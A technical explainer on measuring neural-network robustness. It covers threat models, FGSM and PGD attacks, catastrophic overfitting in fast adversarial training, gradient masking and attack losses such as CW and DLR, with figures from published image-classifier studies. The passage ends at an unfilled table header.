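# Testing the Robustness of Neural Networks: Adversarial Attacks, Natural Corruptions and System Noise

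## What a robustness test measures

Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its performance when something disturbs its input or the system that runs it. A neural network that classifies photographs with few errors may fail when fog obscures the scene, when someone deliberately alters the pixels, or when a phone's software decodes the image file slightly differently. Researchers have built separate tests for each of these conditions, mostly for image models, and different groups use "robustness" to refer to different conditions. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) reviewed several hundred papers in *A.I. Robustness* and judged the concept ill-defined. A robustness score therefore means little unless the reader knows which disturbances the testers allowed and how they chose them.

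### Classifiers and accuracy

Most of the tests concern classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a long list of pixel values, and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. For each class the network computes a raw score, which practitioners call a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function named softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so that they can serve as probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

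pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

If the logits for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 4, 3 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss here is 0.33 if the picture shows a cat and 1.33 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal parameters, to reduce the average loss over many examples. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and change the image to increase the loss. In this example, raising the "dog" logit by slightly more than one point relative to "cat" is enough to change the prediction.

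Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Most results in this field come from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, which makes it small enough for experiments that need a lot of computation. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images. Researchers commonly crop these images to 224 by 224 pixels.

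### Which changes count

A meaningful robustness test has to limit how the input can be changed, because anyone can make a classifier fail by painting the whole image black. The threat model states these limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) includes the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities in the threat model. The goal may be any misclassification or one particular wrong class. The paper recommends assuming a "white-box" adversary, who has the model's complete weights and knows how any defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once the secret is out. Benchmark papers often use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean only the set of allowed changes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as all valid inputs within a distance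 ε of the original.

That distance can be measured in several ways. The l-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single colour value. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A very common limit on CIFAR-10 is an l-infinity distance of 8/255, which lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.03 and an l2 distance of about 1.7, whereas changing one value from its minimum to its maximum gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The first change is therefore smaller by l-infinity but larger by l2, so a score under an l-infinity limit is not comparable with a score under an l2 limit.

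Neither distance matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a person, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255, which puts the shifted picture outside the threat model. Carlini and colleagues concede that these limits describe real threats poorly. They defend the limits as precise enough for careful work, and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, a model that passes a test under these narrow limits may still fail under more realistic ones.

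An adversarial example is an input, changed within the threat model by deliberate search, that the model misclassifies. The best-known defence puts such inputs into the training itself. Adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of the loss at x + δ ].

In adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for changes to each batch of images that raise the loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. This takes longer than ordinary training and usually lowers clean accuracy. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method. Ordinary training took 3 seconds per pass through the data and reached 94.85% clean accuracy; adversarial training took 30 seconds and reached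 83.83%.

### Worst case, average case and consistency

Once the allowed changes are settled, a tester can still measure robustness to them in different ways. A worst-case test counts an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, even if there are trillions of them.

An average-case test measures how often a typical disturbance causes an error. The tester specifies how disturbances arise, for example as random noise of a given strength or as fog at five densities, then draws samples and counts mistakes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness this way, as expected accuracy when corruptions occur with roughly their real-world frequency. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough for a fair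 estimate of a mean, but that no comparable shortcut exists for a maximum. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a single failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, although a search directed at the failure can.

Image classifiers show a very large gap between average-case and worst-case robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks that differed only in training method. They added uniform random noise with a radius of 0.03, close to 8/255, to measure the average case. They ran several attacks to measure the worst case, including 20 steps of Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the loss in small steps, and a 20-step attack named CW after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

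| Training method | Clean accuracy | Correct under random noise | Correct after PGD | Correct after CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| On the most damaging random draws (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 33.45% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 49.46% | 49.18% |

The ordinary network withstands random noise almost perfectly but has no robustness to perturbations found by deliberate search. Training on random noise improves robustness to that noise but leaves robustness to deliberate search near zero. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) also reports this pattern from earlier work. Adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness.

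Zhang and colleagues computed the noise column only over images that the network had classified correctly without noise, whereas the attack columns cover every test image. This is why the ordinary network's 97.64% under noise can exceed its clean accuracy of 94.85%. Over all test images, it is right both before and after the noise is added about 92.6% of the time.

An average-case figure also depends heavily on the assumed disturbance. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise radius to 0.12, the ordinary network's score fell to 47.07% with uniform noise and to 30.6% with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. An average can also hide errors concentrated on a few inputs. At a radius of 0.03, the mean score was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of the correctly classified images kept their label in at least 99% of random draws, and the remaining tenth accounted for most of the errors.

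Consistency is whether a model gives the same answer when it runs on another system or receives a nearly identical input. Accuracy doesn't measure this. Two phones can each classify 60 of 100 pictures correctly and still disagree on 80 of them, if their mistakes fall on different pictures. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020) tested one fixed network on photographs that five phones took of the same objects, displayed on a screen in a darkened room. Accuracy was similar across the phones, between 59% and 64%, but on 14–17% of the images at least one phone's photograph led to a correct answer and at least one other's to a wrong answer. Saving the raw photographs from two of the phones at three levels of JPEG compression barely changed accuracy (54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5%), but 7.6% of the images were classified correctly at one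 level and incorrectly at another.

Because each phone took its own picture, the 14–17% includes the effects of differences in the phones' cameras and image processing. Cidon and colleagues also ran the network on identical image files across the phones and found no evidence that processors or operating systems were a significant cause.

Measures of consistency differ in whether they use the correct label. Cidon and colleagues count an image as unstable only when one answer is right and another is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich ignore the label and compare the predictions on a slightly altered image and its neighbour, so a model that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent by their measure.

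### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes verifying this exactly as computationally intractable in general. The standard substitute it describes is to run an attack on every correctly classified input and report the share the model still classifies correctly.

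A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, because anyone can check the adversarial example. If the attack fails, the image may still not be robust, since the search may have stopped too early or moved in a bad direction. Because an attack can miss images that some allowed change would break, reported robust accuracy is always at least as high as the true value. A stronger attack breaks more of these images and brings the reported figure closer to the true one.

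The third row of the table shows how wide the gap can be. That network was trained with CVaR (conditional value-at-risk, a term from finance), a method that samples random disturbances and trains on the most harmful share of them. It classified 41.79% of the test images correctly after 10 steps of PGD and 33.45% after 20 steps, but none under CW. The PGD results alone would have suggested that it had a good part of the robustness of an adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell much less, from 49.46% under PGD to 46.34% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds. The 46.34% figure is still an upper bound on that network's accuracy under the strongest possible attack.

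Ordinary mistakes in testing tend to inflate the robustness score. A bug in the attack code, a badly chosen step size or too few steps will cause the attack to miss adversarial examples. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for defended models, write that faulty evaluations usually overestimate robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has yet designed.

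Certified robustness gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy. For a particular input, a mathematical proof shows that no allowed change can alter the prediction. The bound is the share of inputs whose predictions are both correct and proven, and *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that no adversary within the limits can push accuracy below it. If 30% of predictions on a test set are correct and proven, and the best attack leaves 50% correct, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 50%.

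*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) combines several attacks into a "worst-case" score and calls it a lower bound of adversarial robustness. This term can be confusing, because the score is the lowest that could be obtained but is still at or above the true value.

### Adversarial, natural and system noise

Tang and colleagues also provide a widely useful classification of disturbances. They compared 49 established network designs, and more than a thousand automatically generated ones, under three kinds of noise. Adversarial noise comes from an attack on a model. Natural noise, or natural corruption, covers conditions such as blur, snow and sensor noise. System noise comes from the software and hardware around the model, for instance from a different image decoder or resizing method.

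| | Adversarial noise | Natural noise | System noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the particular model | Yes | No | No |
| Visible to people | No | Yes | No |
| Frequency in practice | Low | High | High |
| Computational cost | High | Middle | Low |

Adversarial noise depends on the model, so the tester has to compute it afresh for each network, which takes a lot of computation. The same set of foggy images, however, can be used to test every network. System noise is easy to overlook because it is both frequent and invisible.

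Testers usually measure the worst case for adversarial noise, the average case for natural noise and consistency for system noise, but other pairings are possible. For example, *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark for system noise, covers up to eleven resizing methods and reports both the mean and the largest loss of accuracy across them. Because testers can try every method on such a short list, the largest loss is the exact worst case for those methods on that test set. There are too many possible pixel changes within 8/255 to try them all.

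The boundaries between the kinds are also loose. Hendrycks and Dietterich list JPEG compression as a natural corruption, along with fog and frost. But compression was one of the differences between devices in the phone experiment, and *SysNoise* treats JPEG decoding as system noise. Universal perturbations, single patterns that cause errors when added to many different images, are a borderline case of adversarial noise. Tang and colleagues describe them as independent of the input, although their own classification marks adversarial noise as specific to the image.

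Quantisation fits this scheme least well. Networks normally store and process numbers in 32-bit floating-point format, and quantisation replaces these with 16-bit floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers, which need less memory and run faster on suitable chips. *SysNoise* counts the resulting loss of accuracy as system noise because some hardware accepts only the shorter formats. But engineers often choose quantisation in advance, and can then train the network to compensate for the lost precision. *SysNoise* deliberately omits this training to measure how much accuracy an unprepared model loses. Its quantisation figures therefore describe networks that first run at low precision when they are deployed, and a team that had planned for 8-bit arithmetic from the start could expect a smaller loss.

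## How FGSM and PGD turn gradients into a robustness score

FGSM (the Fast Gradient Sign Method) and PGD both use the slope of the loss to search for adversarial examples. During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss would change with each weight. It can also compute how the loss would change with each colour value in the image, using one forward and one backward pass through the network. This list of slopes is the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(x, y) for an image x with correct label y. Slightly increasing a colour value raises the loss if its entry in the gradient is positive, and slightly decreasing it raises the loss if the entry is negative.

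### FGSM and the linear case

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value with a nonzero slope moves by the full budget ε. The tester then clips any value outside the valid colour range.

In a linear model this is the best possible attack. Take a two-class model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive score for the correct class. Changing one input shifts the score by the weight times the change, whatever happens to the other inputs. The largest drop therefore comes from moving every input by ε against the sign of its weight. For 3,072 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the drop is

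(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel out. With every weight of size 0.01, randomly changing each input up or down by 8/255 typically moves the score by (8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times less than when every sign follows the gradient. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 388 for an ImageNet crop with 150,528 colour values. This cancellation accounts for much of the gap between random noise and deliberate search in the earlier CIFAR-10 results.

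Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear model, logistic regression, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that deep networks also behave almost linearly, and found that a deep network classifying all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. Training on images with random changes of plus or minus ε only reduced this to 86.2%, whereas training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

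*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later challenged the claim that networks are nearly linear, finding significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions. Many networks consist of very many linear pieces joined together. Crossing from one piece to the next barely affects the attack if the slope stays nearly the same, but a large change in slope can make FGSM fail.

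### A curved case

Suppose that an attacker can change one input by an amount d between −1 and 1. Call the correct class's score minus the highest other score the margin, so that a negative margin is an error, and let the margin be

1 − 6d + 5.5d².

At d = 0 the margin is 1 and its slope is −6, so FGSM jumps to d = 1. The margin there is 0.5, not the −5 that a constant slope would give, because the curve has turned upwards. A tester using FGSM would therefore record the input as robust. But a step of only 0.25 in the same direction gives a margin of about −0.16, which is an error. Every d between about 0.21 and 0.89 causes an error, and FGSM misses them all because it tests only d = 1.

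### The PGD loop

PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the slope after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used a version that starts from the unmodified image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from many random points instead. For each correctly classified image, the procedure with random starts is as follows:

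1. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take the sign of each entry and move each colour value by the step size α in that direction.
4. Project the image back into the allowed set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken N steps.
6. Run the model on the result. If the prediction is wrong, count the image as broken.
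7. Otherwise restart from a new random point, and count the image as robust only if every restart fails.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. Under an l-infinity limit, projection is just clipping. With a budget of 8/255, a colour value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so the projection moves 109 back to 108. A value that began at 3 must stay between 0 and 11, because there are no negative colour values. The word "descent" in the name can be confusing, since the attack climbs the loss. Descending the negative of the loss is the same thing.

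In the curved example, PGD with a step size of 0.25 starting at d = 0 moves to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where the margins are about −0.16, −0.63 and −0.41. The slope has changed sign by 0.75, so the next step goes back to 0.5, and the search then alternates between these two points. It never reaches the lowest margin, near d = 0.55, because the sign of the slope doesn't show how close the minimum is. The attack still succeeds, since it needs only one error and the margin is negative at all three points.

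Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a few PGD steps. When they restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual test images, the final losses were tightly clustered even though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. The conjecture does not hold for the CVaR-trained network in the earlier table, which partly withstood PGD but not CW, another attack that follows gradients.

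### Which settings a paper must report

To interpret a score such as "46% under PGD", a reader needs to know the distance measure and ε, the step size, the number of steps, the starting point, the number of restarts, the loss that the attack maximises and the images attacked. FGSM fixes the step size and the number of steps, but the paper should say which label the attack used.

The attack can travel no farther than the step size times the number of steps, so the effect of each setting depends on the other. In the curved example, a search starting at d = −1 needs five steps of 0.25 to reach an error. A tester who stopped after three steps would find a margin of 2.84 and count the input as safe. Steps that are too large can jump over errors, as FGSM does.

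The differences are smaller on PGD-trained networks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) measured 48.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10 steps, 46.74% with 20 and 46.31% with 50. Restarts can matter even less. On ImageNet with a budget of 2/255, *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) measured 43.46% with one restart and 43.43% with ten. Neither result carries over to a model with a more irregular loss, so papers still need to report the number of steps and restarts.

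Wong and colleagues report running PGD on CIFAR-10 with 50 steps of size 2/255 and ten restarts. This takes 500 gradient computations for an image that the attack never fools, compared with one for FGSM. They note that two scores they copied from earlier papers came from weaker tests, one with 20 steps and ten restarts and the other with 20 steps and no restarts. Those scores might have been lower under the stronger test, so a difference of a point or less between the papers is hard to interpret.

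### Label leaking

FGSM needs a label to compute the loss, and testers often supply the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues found a problem with this when they trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples. The attack apparently made images easier to classify, since the model's accuracy was 76.6% on clean images but between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images, depending on the budget.

Their explanation is that a single step based on the correct label changes the image in a simple, predictable way, and that the network learns to recognise the label from the change. They call this label leaking, and count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies one built without it. The effect vanished with attacks that don't need the true label, and also with iterative attacks, presumably because many small steps produce less predictable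 changes. They advise against using the true label in FGSM tests and suggest using the model's most likely prediction instead.

Label leaking had gone unnoticed on smaller problems. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older MNIST classifier, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far fewer than the errors the attack caused.

One-step training is still inadequate after the leak is removed. Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on single steps towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, a method that does not use the true label. At a budget of 8/255, the network scored 74.5% against that attack but only 3.0% against the iterative version. An ordinary network scored 1.8% against the iterative version, so the training added almost no protection against it.

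### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training remained attractive because FGSM needs only one gradient computation to build each batch of adversarial examples, while PGD with N steps needs N. Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training can make networks robust to PGD, but that small changes in the training procedure determine whether it does. They trained the following networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

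| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Correct after PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

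Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their best FGSM network matches the scores they took from earlier papers, but it scores 4.6 points lower than the PGD network they trained with the same speed-ups.

They called the failures in the table "catastrophic overfitting." The model withstands only the attack it trained against, and its PGD accuracy falls to zero even on the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a model still does well on its training images but worse on new ones.

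*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked a ResNet-18 through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly collapsed from 40.1% to 0.0%. Its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made the network appear about twice as robust as before.

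The curved example shows how both can happen at once. FGSM training penalises a high loss only at the end of the full step. A network can avoid this penalty by keeping the margin positive over the whole allowed range, or by bending the loss so that the margin dips below zero partway and recovers by the end. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Before that, the loss PGD reached was on average never more than 5% above the loss FGSM reached, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD.

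In a much smaller network with four filters, they traced the bending to one filter, which had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify particular filters responsible in deep networks.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, even before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images when it should raise it. The curved example behaves this way if 5.5 is replaced by 6.5. The margin at d = 1 is then 1.5, higher than at the start, although smaller changes to the input still cause errors.

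Researchers still disagree about why training moves into this state. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the FGSM pattern to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted signal that a network learns to respond to in place of the image content. This is close to the explanation for label leaking. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, argues instead that the weights drift into the collapsed state, and that training doesn't push them back because the loss is hardly any worse there. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value. The two explanations may be compatible, since one concerns what the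 network has learned and the other how its weights reached that state.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to measure PGD accuracy during training and stop before it collapses. This gave 38.86% robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' experiment, but it cut clean accuracy by 14 points because training ended too soon.

According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, random starts work better because clipping then shortens the average change, and the slope at the start is a better guide over a short distance. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% they obtained with random starts. Their explanation also fits the failure at 16/255 in the table, since a step that long ends at the edge of the budget from any starting point. Wong and colleagues suggested instead that the network needs to see changes from the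 whole allowed range, including small ones. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran PGD training with every colour value forced to the edge of its range, robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so this variety is probably not why random starts help.

Shorter steps only delay the problem until larger budgets. With random starts, FGSM training worked up to a budget of 9/255 and gave 0% at 10/255. Even training with two PGD steps collapsed at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore developed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, losing much of the time saved. *SORA* (2026) lists other types of remedies, including step sizes that adapt during training and starting points taken from earlier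 perturbations.

By 2026 the best of these methods came close to multi-step training on standard benchmarks. Pan and Yao compared more than twenty, using the same networks and training schedules and three random seeds for each. On CIFAR-10, a one-step method called LIET reached 49.99% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,605 seconds of training, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% after 7,027 seconds. Pan and Yao are also among LIET's inventors, so the comparison is not fully independent.

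Other methods remained unreliable. ELLE, which encourages the loss to stay locally linear, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.27 points across seeds. NuAT slightly beat LIET on CIFAR-10 but scored only 14.41% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, compared with LIET's 26.64%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reached 49.62% on CIFAR-10 by changing the shape of the attack step. The same method with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds.

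The benchmark can also make collapses hard to see because, for each run, Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% under AutoAttack in their results, but when Pan repeated it with the same settings, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 on all three seeds. The score comes from the best checkpoint, so a team that kept the final weights could end up with no robustness.

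Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it, though it was triggered in only one of them. The mean AutoAttack score with the reset was 50.45%. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The remedy also fails for plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually collapses too.

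Detecting the collapse requires a sufficiently strong attack. Pan found that the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch, while clean accuracy rose. Accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 also rose, to 86%, even as ten-step PGD defeated the model. The three-step attack failed mainly because the gradients near the image no longer pointed towards the errors. It could also move a colour value by at most 6/255 from where the search started, but this mattered less. In another run, ten-step PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared. Pan knows of no measurement on held-out images that would have revealed this loss.

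## Why PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist

PGD relies on the gradient at every step, so it can fail when the gradient is zero, points in an unhelpful direction or changes at random. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Catastrophic overfitting makes gradients useless to FGSM, and several other properties make them useless to PGD. PGD can also fail on a model with useful gradients if the tester chooses a poor step size.

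### A fixed step size

Standard PGD keeps the same step size throughout the search. Suppose that the margin in the earlier curved example, where a negative value means an error, bends more sharply:

1 − 6d + 8.5d².

Every d between about 0.27 and 0.44 now causes an error. PGD with a step size of 0.25, starting at d = 0, moves to 0.25, where the margin is 0.03, then to 0.5, where it is 0.125, and then back to 0.25. It keeps alternating between these two points, so running more steps never finds an error. Halving the step size to 0.125 when PGD is at 0.25 moves it to 0.375, where the margin is −0.05 and the attack succeeds.

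Croce and Hein observed a similar plateau on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and the runs with extremely small steps did not end with better results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

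Their replacement, Auto-PGD, leaves only the number of steps for the tester to choose. It starts with a step size η of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and reduces it according to how the search is going. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement, a technique known as momentum. The attack computes an ordinary PGD point u and then combines it with the last move:

uₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

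xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75 (uₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25 (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve η. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals give the attack time to explore the allowed set with large steps. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
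- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The 75% rule detects a search like the one above, where only every second step raises the loss. The rule about the highest loss detects longer cycles, in which most steps raise the loss but never above its earlier maximum. After halving the step size, Auto-PGD continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

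Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat all six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which the extreme fixed step size of 2ε worked best. On average, though, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only slightly further, to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with another loss lowered Auto-PGD's figure to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered considerably more than the step size.

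### Saturated softmax

For an image of class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ,

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes. If the network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

With only two classes, and w for the wrong one, the gradient is p_w (∇ₓz_w − ∇ₓz_y). Suppose the correct logit is 120 higher than the wrong one. Then

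p_w = exp(−120) / (1 + exp(−120)) ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³.

The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds p_w to zero and every entry of the gradient becomes exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point, however many steps it takes.

Dividing both logits by 100 reduces the gap to 1.2 and raises p_w to 0.23. The slopes of the logits also become 100 times smaller, but this doesn't affect PGD because it uses only their signs. The larger logit stays larger, so the network makes the same decision on every image and has the same adversarial examples. Conversely, someone could multiply a fragile network's logits by a large constant and raise its PGD score almost to its clean accuracy without making it more robust. Scaling the logits can also distort robustness measures that use derivatives of the probabilities.

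Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a budget of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack rarely succeeded. Rescaling alone made the estimate of robustness much more accurate. On the full test set, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered the unscaled network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%. With a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, Auto-PGD lowered it to 41.16%.

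More precise arithmetic raises the threshold but does not remove it. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, calculate that the gradient becomes zero at a gap of about 16.64 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.28 in 32-bit and 744.44 in 64-bit. When they measured the gaps in the network from Atzmon and colleagues, most were above the 32-bit threshold, and many were in the thousands, where even 64-bit arithmetic gives a gradient of zero.

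### Losses that avoid saturation

An attack does not have to climb the loss that the network was trained on. The CW loss uses the logits directly:

CW = max zᵢ − z_y,

where the maximum is over the wrong classes. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the network makes a mistake. Its gradient has no probability in front of it and does not vanish at a gap of 120. The CW attack that defeated the CVaR-trained network in the earlier comparison uses this margin. The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, however, so dividing them by an enormous constant could in principle make its gradient too small to represent.

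Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z_first − z_third),

where z_first and z_third are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example from the first section, a picture of a cat has logits of 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The DLR loss is −(4 − 3)/(4 − 0) = −0.25, and it remains −0.25 if all three logits are multiplied by 100 or increased by 7. It lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive for a misclassified one. The formula needs at least three classes.

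A targeted version pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t. It puts z_y − z_t in the numerator and replaces z_third in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. Otherwise, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the target class ranked third, and the loss would be stuck at −1. Croce and Hein ran the targeted version against the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. It found more adversarial examples than the untargeted version with five random restarts on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but usually did worse on MNIST.

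The CW and DLR losses use only a few of the logits, and Yu and Xu argue that this wastes information. Their MIFPE loss ("minimise the impact of floating-point errors") keeps the cross-entropy formula but first divides all the logits by the current gap between the highest and second-highest, so the rescaled gap is always 1. The attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient.

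They compared the four losses using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table shows four of their CIFAR-10 networks, all tested with a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The last column gives each network's lowest accuracy on RobustBench, which came from a group of attacks that used at least 4,900 steps.

| Network | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
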